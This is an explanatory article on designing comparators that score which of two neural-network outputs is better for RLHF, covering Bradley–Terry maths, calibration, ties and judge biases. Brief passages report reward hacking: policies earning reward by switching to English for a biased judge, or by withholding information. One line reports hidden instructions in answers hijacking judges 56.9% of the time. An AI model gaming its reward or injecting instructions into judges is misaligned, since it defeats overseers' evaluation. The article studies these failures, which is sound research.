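# Preference functions that score which of two neural network outputs is better: designing the comparator and defining its probabilities

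## Background: comparing two outputs and training on the result

A preference function takes a prompt and two outputs that a neural network produced for it, and returns the probability that the first output is better than the second. The outputs may be summaries, chat replies, images or the movements of a simulated robot. Developers use this probability to train the network to produce more of the outputs that would probably win such a comparison. This kind of training did much to turn raw language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions.

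### Why compare instead of grade

Nobody has a formula for a good summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) calls automatic metrics rough proxies for quality. People can recognise quality, but if they grade each output alone from 1 to 10, they have no reference point and must keep the meaning of a 7 consistent themselves. Comparing two outputs gives them a reference point, because they can judge one against the other.

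In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In tests without people, they trained their algorithm on either true scores or comparisons derived from those scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people rating image captions worked faster and agreed more when they compared than when they graded.

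Grades should be at least as informative as comparisons, provided that raters would produce the same grades under either method. A grade on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, while a comparison yields a single bit, and sorting the grades recovers the comparisons. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that individual grades were often much noisier than individual comparisons across a variety of tasks. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates only when they had little enough noise, and the paper advises measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that because each comparison carries little information, a model can more easily credit the wrong feature of the winning output. The case for comparing is therefore empirical, and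 it looks strongest for open-ended text, where there is no agreed meaning for a given grade.

People disagree about comparisons too. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic study of chat models, researchers and paid crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of answers and found moderate agreement among the five annotators it kept. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. A record that A beat B doesn't show whether A would win nearly every time or only slightly more than half the time, which is why it helps to ask for a probability.

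### The training loop

The network in training goes by the name of policy, written π. For each prompt x it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y. One round of training runs like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt x, say a Reddit post that needs a summary.
2. It samples two outputs, y and y'. Both may come from the current policy, or y' may come from another one, such as an earlier version.
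3. A comparator, meaning any working implementation of a preference function, returns the probability that y beats y'.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that y becomes more likely if that probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version of step 4. Apart from a penalty term discussed below, the push on y is the probability minus 1/2. A probability of 0.75 pushes y up by 0.25, a probability of 0.25 pushes it down by the same amount, and a probability of 0.5 gives no push. Subtracting 1/2 makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

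A person could do the comparing in step 3, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) needs far more comparisons than anyone can pay for. The usual solution is to have people compare a modest sample of outputs, train a second network to predict their choices, and use its predictions in place of theirs. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acted while contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and the predictor was repeatedly refitted to their latest choices. When the researchers instead collected comparisons only at the start, the policy moved on to behaviour that the predictor's early data did not cover. On the game Pong, it sometimes learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, so the rallies went on forever.

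The idea is older than that system. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues later applied it to deep neural networks, teaching a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. By 2019 other researchers had applied the method to text, including summaries, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and a set of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. Labelers preferred the outputs of its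 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The Anthropic study applied the method to chat the same year, asking people to choose between two candidate replies at each turn of a conversation with a model.

### The preference function and its arithmetic

The notation for a preference function is P(y ≻ y' | x): the probability, between 0 and 1, that output y beats output y' for prompt x. Munos and colleagues suggest reading it as the chance that a person picked at random would prefer y. They also require antisymmetry, which means that the two ways of posing the question must add up to 1:

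P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1

It follows that an output against an exact copy of itself scores 1/2.

Now take two summaries of the same post, A and B, and suppose that A truly beats B 75% of the time. Then P(A ≻ B | x) is 0.75 and P(B ≻ A | x) is 0.25. The odds on A are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds, is ln 3, or about 1.10. In general:

log-odds = ln( P / (1 − P) )

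The sigmoid function σ undoes this and turns any log-odds z back into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Probability that A wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Log-odds are convenient because they have no upper or lower limit, so a neural network can output any number and the sigmoid will convert it to a valid probability. Swapping the two outputs flips the sign of the log-odds. In the most common design, the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the difference between two scores, one for each output. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the log-odds more than twice as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75, although the change in probability is much smaller.

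To train a comparator on recorded choices, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. Write t = 1 if y won the recorded comparison and t = 0 if it lost, and P for the comparator's answer:

loss = −[ t ln P + (1 − t) ln(1 − P) ]

The loss is small when the comparator gave a high probability to what actually happened. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* shows, for the Bradley–Terry case, that minimising the average loss is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time. If the comparator returns 0.75 for A, its loss is 0.29 when A wins and 1.39 when B wins, which averages 0.56. If it returns 0.9, the average rises to 0.65, because the loss when B wins is now 2.30. If it returns 0.5, the average is 0.69. The average is lowest at exactly 0.75, so a comparator can learn probabilities from records that name only a winner, given enough of them.

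Two more quantities concern the policy. The KL penalty (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler) is a charge for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. If r(x, y) is the reward for an output, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where β sets the strength. An output that the policy has made twice as likely as it was under the reference loses 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward was fitted, which is the difficulty that produced the endless rallies in Pong.

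Win rate is the average probability of beating outputs drawn from a stated opponent. For a policy π against an opponent π', with E standing for the average over prompts and over both policies' outputs:

win rate = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ],  with y from π and y' from π'

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that an evaluation must be a win rate if it rises with the preference probability on any single pair and weights prompts and outputs by how often they occur. Each probability may first be passed through an increasing function. The proof leaves the choice of opponent open, but that choice affects the win rate. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Because a win rate is an average, different sets of probabilities can also produce the same value.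 A policy can reach a win rate of 0.75 by beating every opposing output 75% of the time, or by always beating half of them and beating the rest half the time.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A comparator is calibrated if, among all pairs it scores 0.9, the favoured output wins 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Without calibration, a score of 0.9 can't be reliably read as a 90% chance of winning. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

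The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped to make standard. For a comparator, first write each pair so that the output with the higher probability comes first. Then sort the n pairs into bins by stated probability. In each bin B_m, take the gap between the share of pairs that the favoured output won, acc(B_m), and the average stated probability, conf(B_m). The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

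ECE = Σ_m ( |B_m| / n ) · | acc(B_m) − conf(B_m) |

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the bins are weighted because otherwise a bin with a few pairs would count as much as one with many.

Suppose a comparator scores 100 comparisons at 0.9, all of them like A and B, where the favoured output's true probability of winning is 0.75. The favoured output wins 75 times, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Yet the comparator picked the likelier winner every time, and no comparator could have picked better. If the test also included 300 comparisons scored 0.6, of which the favoured output won 180, those comparisons would have no gap and the overall ECE would fall to 0.0375.

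A comparator can also be well calibrated but useless. If the order of each pair is random, a comparator that always returns 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but it never identifies the better output. Calibration and accuracy therefore need separate tests, even if they often occur together. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration of reward models, which score one output at a time, correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark.

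Calibration also depends on whose choices are recorded. The Anthropic study found that its preference models were very well calibrated when trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons alone, but those comparisons recorded the choices of crowdworkers, with whom Anthropic's researchers often disagreed. Aggregating votes also changes what the comparator should predict. If each person has a 0.75 probability of choosing A over B, but 100 people vote and only the majority's choice is recorded, A will win almost every time. A prediction of 0.75 will then look badly underconfident, even though it is correct for a single voter.

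### What a designer has to decide

The designer of a comparator must choose what it reads besides the prompt and the two outputs, and whether its probability is that a random person prefers A, that one particular rater does, or that A is correct. The probability can come from a difference of scores, from a network that reads both outputs together, or from a language model prompted to say which output is better. The comparator may learn from comparisons and keep learning as the policy changes, or it may stay fixed throughout. How much an error in the probability matters depends on how training uses it. Suppose the comparator returns 0.9 for A over B when it should return 0.75. A method that keeps only the winner is unaffected. One that weights the update by P − 1/2 uses 0.40 instead of 0.25, and one that weights it by the log-odds uses exactly twice the correct weight.

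## What the comparator is given and what its probability refers to

We can't tell whether 0.9 is too high a probability for A over B without knowing the comparator's inputs and the event the probability refers to. A comparator given information about who is asking may correctly return a different probability from one given only the question. A probability of 0.9 could mean that 90% of people prefer A, that one person would choose A in 90% of repeated comparisons, or it could express uncertainty in the comparator's prediction.

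### The prompt and the two outputs

The prompt includes everything available to the policy when it generated its outputs. In a chat, this includes the earlier turns as well as the latest question. For an AI agent, it also includes stored memories and search results. A comparator given less information than the policy had may be unable to detect that an output left out something important.

Human raters face the same problem. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons between messages that AI agents might send on a user's behalf. The raters read a short account of the situation, the user's instruction and the two messages, but not the long record from which the agent drew its facts. In practice, they identified omissions in one message largely by looking at what the other included. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was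 0.12 on omissions and 0.56 on whether a message leaked private details. These values overstate the difference in agreement, because kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, and raters marked few omissions. Raw agreement was 76% on omissions and 78% on leaks. Still, raters would probably miss something absent from both messages, and so would a comparator trained on their choices.

Comparators also react to features unrelated to quality, such as the language of the outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade outputs, on 14,042 exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages besides English. Each judge chose between a correct and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language. An unbiased judge would be right equally often whichever answer was in English.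 Most of the judges were right more often when the correct answer was in English, so they were partly choosing English for its own sake. When the question itself was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured answers in the other language.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than chance. The gaps were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and economics. The judges' preferences correlated only weakly (about −0.3 to −0.4) with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, although one suspected cause is that judges favour predictable text and have seen English most. At equal perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B still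 favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Exam questions are an unusually clean test because one answer is wrong. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts could earn reward by switching to English, whether or not its users want that.

### Written criteria and reference answers

A judge asked only "Which output is better?" has to choose the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Written criteria can specify which meaning is intended, and they also let a judge compare two outputs on one point at a time.

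Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, built a reward in this way. A language model wrote three to five weighted criteria for each of 2,560 prompts. The policy, Qwen3-8B, then wrote eight answers per prompt, and a judge compared all 28 pairs separately under each criterion, which took between 84 and 140 requests. The win rate of answer i on criterion k is

M_ik = (wins + ½ · ties) / 7

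An answer that beats five of the others on accuracy, ties with one and loses to one therefore scores 5.5/7, or 0.79, on accuracy.

To turn these win rates into one reward per answer, the method first adjusts the weights of the criteria. A criterion counts for more if the eight answers differ widely on it, and for less if it ranks them much as another criterion does. The method blends these weights with the original ones and then constructs two imaginary answers, one with the group's best weighted result on every criterion and one with the worst. If D⁺ is an answer's distance from the imaginary best and D⁻ its distance from the imaginary worst, its reward for quality is

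r = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

which is 1 for an answer that is best on everything and 0 for one that is worst on everything.

The resulting policy averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 61.79 for the best rival method that compared pairs and 56.09 for the best that graded answers one by one. When the judge gave all its criterion verdicts on a pair in a single request, the average was 62.23, with a third to a fifth as many requests. Filling the same table with individual grades gave 57.86, so much of the gain came from the comparisons. Splitting the verdict by criterion was not enough by itself to beat the best pairwise rival, since a plain weighted average of the win rates gave 59.83. The same model supplied the rewards and scored the benchmarks, which may favour whichever method follows that model's preferences most closely.

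More detailed criteria can make judging worse. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews the evidence from law, where graders have long used written schemes. It reports that agreement fell when language models elaborated on criteria that people had written, and also when graders had finer labels to choose from. Written criteria don't cover every case, either. In a study of Thai bar exam answers, 22 of 26 judges sided with or near the majority of three examiners where the grading rules gave no guidance, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. Written criteria also don't protect a judge from instructions hidden in an answer. Such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

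A reference answer gives the judge an example of a good output and facts to check against. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human comparisons, with references written by the stronger GPT-4o. The judges matched the human choice 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. Earlier prompts that included a reference but said little about how to use it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The prompt that reached 79.1% told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went beyond it. Under that last instruction, a correct and useful addition may count against an output. The judges were small models by current standards, and GPT-4o itself gained only from high-quality references written by people.

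A judge may also fail to follow its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade single answers against whatever reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the judge's own wrong answer, which suggests that the other references conflicted with what the model had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem looks much smaller in newer models. Where it remains, it matters most for facts that have changed since the judge was trained.

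### Human annotations and the identity of the rater

Another option is to show the judge what people said about earlier outputs for the same prompt. The PrivacyAlign data contain 1,350 pairs of messages with 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who recorded a preference, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. Tamber and colleagues used these data to build two comparators. The first, a judge, was given the two annotated messages for the same situation and every annotator's comments before it compared two new messages. The second was trained on the preferences and leak labels from all the training situations, and was given only the task and the new pair when it made a comparison. Both returned a score from −2 to +2, averaged over both orders of presentation. The policy wrote four messages at a time, and each message's reward was its average score against the other three.

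Annotations increased agreement among four commercial models acting as judges. The average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Some of this increase may come simply from reading the same comments. On 30 situations that the researchers had carefully labeled themselves, the judges' average kappa with those labels on leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges saw annotations of the other message in the pair. The raters' majority vote reached a kappa of 0.62 with the same labels.

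The difference in training was larger. The researchers counted a message as clean if it neither leaked private details nor omitted relevant ones:

| Policy | Clean before training | Clean with trained comparator | Clean with annotated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |

The trained comparators correctly predicted the human verdict on 77% to 83% of held-out pairs. But they were trained without the omission labels, and the policies learned to avoid leaks partly by withholding useful information. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of showing annotations at the moment of judging, because the judge's annotations also covered omissions. The annotated judge also needs human comments on every training prompt. When the same model judged without them, the policy got worse.

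If people want different things, the comparator may need information about the person whose preference it is predicting. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models predict individual users' choices 70% to 75% of the time without any information about the user, because personal wishes overlap with general quality. Accuracy rises to between 98% and 99% when the models are given the user's actual criteria. Adding the user's raw profile instead doesn't close that gap.

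In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), information about the rater helped a comparator little until it had learned how people wanted replies to use that information. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one reply drew on stored memories about them and the other did not. On the 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, a judge that read those memories agreed with the person only 59.6% of the time. It chose the personalised reply much more often than people did. A simple model trained on such choices, which weighed features like unwarranted assumptions about the person, agreed 72.8% of the time on the same pairs.

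Some of a profile's effect may also be unrelated to the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a judge preferred the unpersonalised reply in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile and in 54.8% with it. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of that shift, so the remaining 43% came from having any profile text in the prompt. Anyone who adds a profile to a comparator should run the same control.

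### Other candidates

Showing a judge several outputs in one message saves requests, but the extra candidates can change its choice between the best two. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with five openly available image judges. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from A, B and C, the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt. The researchers then added D, an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had rated 1.1 out of 10. The judge switched to B with near certainty.

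To measure how common this was, they added up to fifty different worse images to each set, one at a time. They did the same with fifty near-identical copies of one worse image to control for noise in the judge's choices. In 34% to 46% of sets, the winner depended on which image they added, compared with 9% to 18% for the copies. The gap was between 22 and 31 percentage points for every judge, and for Qwen3-VL-32B it was still 24.7 points after averaging over orders of presentation. Anything in the message can sway the judge, and the effect depends on the image. Bad images aren't especially disruptive, since a single worse image changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a plain grey square.

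This matters because many training methods sample a group of outputs for one prompt and reward each relative to the others. One poor sample can then change which of the good ones the policy learns from. The researchers' alternative, Swap-Pair, puts only two images in each message. The judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the method adds up its log-odds for one image, x, over the other, y:

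m(x, y) = log-odds for x when shown first + log-odds for x when shown second

If the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, the margin is 1.0 and x wins. An image's reward is its number of wins within the group, plus half a point for each tie. To pick a single best image, the method first drops any candidate that loses to a rival which also beats everything the candidate beats. This ensures that adding such a candidate can't change the winner, even if preferences form a cycle.

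With Swap-Pair, the gap between worse images and copies fell to 1.4 points or less. The researchers then trained two image generators with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, one using Swap-Pair and the other showing the judge all eight images in one message. A separate scoring model preferred the Swap-Pair generator's images to the original generator's on 66.4% of prompts, compared with 55.0% for the other trained generator. People preferred the Swap-Pair generator's images to those of the other trained generator in 58.6% of judgments. Swap-Pair needed 56 messages for each group of eight images instead of one, which nearly doubled the time per training step.

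It is less clear how much of the gain came from hiding the other candidates. Showing all eight images together and averaging over eight orders reached 62.1%, even though the other candidates could still interfere. That is about the same as showing pairs in a single order (62.6%). The experiment is stronger evidence for Swap-Pair as a whole than for any one explanation of why it works.

### Four readings of 0.75

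Suppose a comparator returns 0.75 for y over y'. The number could mean any of the following:

1. Three quarters of people would choose y. This is the reading that Munos and colleagues suggest.
2. One particular rater would choose y on three occasions out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a rater may have a weak but real preference, worth training on.
3. The judge is 75% confident in its own verdict. Swap-Pair's log-odds are of this kind, since they come from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible answers.
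4. There is a 75% chance that y is better by some outside standard, such as factual correctness. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) takes this view when it treats raters as unreliable reporters of one true order.

These can differ completely. For example, half of all people might firmly prefer a formal reply to an invitation, while the other half firmly prefer a casual one. In another case, a judge might compare two answers to "Which element has atomic number 74?", tungsten (correct) and tantalum, and be unable to tell which is right. Of the human raters, 80% might look it up and choose correctly, while the rest always pick tantalum.

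| Reading | Formal over casual | Tungsten over tantalum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One rater's repeated choices | 1 for half the raters, 0 for the others | 1 for most raters, 0 for the rest |
| Judge's confidence | 0.9, if the judge leans towards formal replies | 0.5 |
| Outside standard | none | 1 |

A value of 0.5 should be handled differently in the two cases. Adding raters won't resolve the split over formality, because the population itself is divided. The judge's 0.5 on tungsten reflects ignorance, which a reference answer would fix. A policy trained on the probability minus 1/2 gets no training signal in either case. That is reasonable for formality if one style must serve everyone, but for tungsten it misses a chance to teach the policy a fact.

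Real raters are less consistent than the ones in the example. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. If every rater favoured one side with the same probability each time and never called a tie, that probability would be 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement with the initial choice was 74% when that choice was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

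A training target can also mix how strongly people prefer a message with how many of them prefer it. Tamber and colleagues trained their comparator to predict the average of votes from −2 to +2. An average of +1 may mean that everyone slightly prefers one message, or that half clearly prefer it and half call a tie.

### What pooled labels leave open

Most preference data record one choice per person per pair and don't identify the person. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that such data encode the probability that one output is chosen over the other for a given prompt, whatever process produced the choices. If raters are a random sample of the population, that probability is the share of people who would choose that output. The data can't contain more about the pair, because each label is a yes or no from a new person, and a yes-or-no outcome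 has only one probability to estimate.

Very different populations can therefore look identical. In each of these three, y wins 75% of pooled comparisons:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier choice | Raters who would call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses y three times in four | 37.5% | 37.5% | none |
| Three quarters always choose y, one quarter never do | 37.5% | 0% | none |
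| Half always choose y, half have no preference and guess | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

In the first population, the disagreement is noise, so averaging is the right response. The second population has two groups with firm, opposing preferences, and a policy that always produces y fails a quarter of its users every time. In the third, nobody would mind getting y.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove which extra data would tell such cases apart. They code a choice of y as +1, a choice of y' as −1 and no preference as 0. Let μ be the average over all raters, τ the variance between raters in their personal averages, and α the share of answers that express no preference. If a fair coin settles every forced choice between equals, the pooled probability is

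P(y ≻ y') = (1 + μ) / 2

which contains neither τ nor α. To find τ, ask some raters the same question twice:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ / 2

The three populations above have gaps of 37.5 − 37.5, 37.5 − 0 and 37.5 − 25 points, so their values of τ are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Repeats alone don't reveal α. Measuring it requires letting raters say that they have no preference. If raters settle forced choices other than by a fair coin, even μ becomes uncertain.

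The proof concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, and real data sets are far from unlimited. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 pooled labels for each pair, while the PrivacyAlign training pairs had two to six each. With so few labels per pair, a developer would have to estimate τ across many pairs and assume that those pairs are similar.

Repeating questions also doesn't identify raters who consistently interpret the criterion differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers but judge a different quality from everyone else. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), identifying the underlying types of rater requires rankings of three or more outputs, so measuring how much raters differ on one pair is not enough.

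Pooling also hides strength of preference. Suppose half of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.4. The pooled share is 0.65, which has log-odds of 0.62, but the average of the two groups' log-odds is 0.90. If everyone chose A with probability 0.65, the pooled share would be the same, but the average log-odds would be 0.62. Anonymous data cannot distinguish these two populations, however much of it is collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example in which users with varied tastes produce the same pooled comparisons as users who are indifferent to everything.

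### Ties

Raters who are asked to pick a winner have to record a preference, even though they may not have one. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found a pair of answers in a widely used training set that gave nearly the same facts about a ballet dancer. GPT-4 had scored both 8.5, yet the data set listed one as the winner. If raters can call a tie, a developer can handle it in three ways.

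The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, which makes the probability P(win) + ½ P(tie). The probabilities that each output beats the other still add up to 1, and they match the average result of a forced choice in which a fair coin settles ties. MatrixReward and Swap-Pair both count ties this way. However, a pair on which everyone is indifferent gets the same probability, ½, as a pair that splits people evenly.

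Developers can also drop ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 148 ties out of 821 judgments and then all the "slightly better" choices. This made the labels cleaner, but the comparator's accuracy refers only to pairs on which people had a strong preference.

The third way is to give ties a probability of their own. The model that Guo and colleagues use follows one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. Each output has a positive strength, λ for y and λ' for y', and a number φ ≥ 1 sets how large an advantage must be before raters notice it:

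P(y wins) = λ / (λ + φλ')

P(y' wins) = λ' / (λ' + φλ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(y wins) − P(y' wins)

When φ is 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. If λ = 3 and λ' = 1, y would then win with probability 0.75. If φ = 2 instead, y wins with probability 3/5 = 0.60, y' wins with probability 1/7 = 0.14, and the remaining 0.26 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives y a probability of 0.73, while dropping ties gives 0.60 / 0.74 = 0.81. A policy trained on the probability minus 1/2 would therefore get a signal of 0.23 with the first method and 0.31 with the second, from the same raters and the same two outputs.

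The size of that distortion depends on the tie model. In the alternative Davidson proposed in 1970, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, and dropping ties leaves the odds between the outputs at exactly 3 to 1. A developer can test which model fits the data better only if the ties have been kept.

A separate tie outcome also changes what a model learns. If two tied outputs already have equal scores, Guo and colleagues' training loss leaves the scores unchanged, while the usual loss would still raise the score of whichever output is labeled the winner in the data set. In their tests, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predicted preferences better when trained with this loss than with the standard one, and it also helped on data without ties.

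However, φ reflects the raters as well as the outputs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never called a tie while another called ties in 25.7% of comparisons, and annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. With a single φ for everyone, one person's habit of calling ties would count as evidence that the outputs are alike.

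## Giving each output one score and comparing the scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, an output's score, written r(x, y), is the logarithm of its strength λ. A reward model reads the prompt x and one output y and returns this score. To compare two outputs, we run the reward model on each one separately and subtract one score from the other.

### From noisy impressions to a probability

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about noise. Suppose that outputs y and y' have fixed qualities r and r', and that a rater's impression of each output is its quality plus some noise, g for y and g' for y'. The rater picks whichever output makes the better impression. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) treats the noise as the biases of different annotators, but it could also be one person's inconsistency from day to day.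 The assumption is that g and g' are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right.

Write d for r − r'. Output y wins if g' is less than g + d. A Gumbel variable is below any number t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), so for a given g, output y wins with probability exp(−u·e^(−d)), where u = e^(−g). This u has density e^(−u), and averaging over it gives

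P(y ≻ y' | x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) · e^(−u·e^(−d)) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(r − r')

If summary A scores 1.2 and summary B scores 0.1, the gap is 1.1 and A wins with probability σ(1.1) = 0.75.

Normal noise gives Thurstone's model, which dates from 1927. If the noise has standard deviation s for y and s' for y', then

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Φ( (r − r') / √(s² + s'²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.81. Normal noise with the same spread turns the gap of 1.1 into a probability of 0.73, so the two models nearly agree on ordinary pairs. They disagree about rare upsets. At a gap of 7, the weaker output wins about once in 1,100 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 17,500 under Thurstone. Hardly any preference data could settle which is right, and Sun and colleagues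 put the choice of Bradley–Terry down to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

Both derivations show that scores are measured in units of rater noise. If more careful raters compared the same two summaries, the noise would shrink and the fitted gap between their scores would grow.

### What the form fixes

Swapping the two outputs flips the sign of the score difference d, and σ(d) and σ(−d) always add up to 1, so the comparator is antisymmetric without training. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Raters normally compare outputs for the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 3 for a summary and 1 for a poem written for another prompt therefore doesn't show that the summary is better.

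Comparisons between outputs for different prompts would fix these constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially when the outputs for each prompt were similar. However, they used a scoring model to judge the outputs, and people may find it harder to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax.

The gap between two outputs' scores determines the probability that one beats the other, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) expresses this restriction as a count of free parameters. A table of preference probabilities for n outputs has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, while Bradley–Terry has n − 1. For eight outputs,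 the counts are 28 and 7. Having fewer parameters means the model needs much less data, but it can't represent most of the tables that raters might produce.

### Fitting the scores to recorded choices

Maximum likelihood means minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison of two scores, that loss is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

and its slope pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's by 1 minus the probability that the model gave the winner. At the gap of 1.1, a win for A pushes the gap up by 0.25 and a win for B pushes it down by 0.75. Three wins for every loss balance exactly, so the gap stays at 1.1. If A wins every recorded comparison, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing forever. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for the learned score gaps that gets worse as probabilities approach 0 or 1, and they conclude that the pairs should be fairly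 close in quality.

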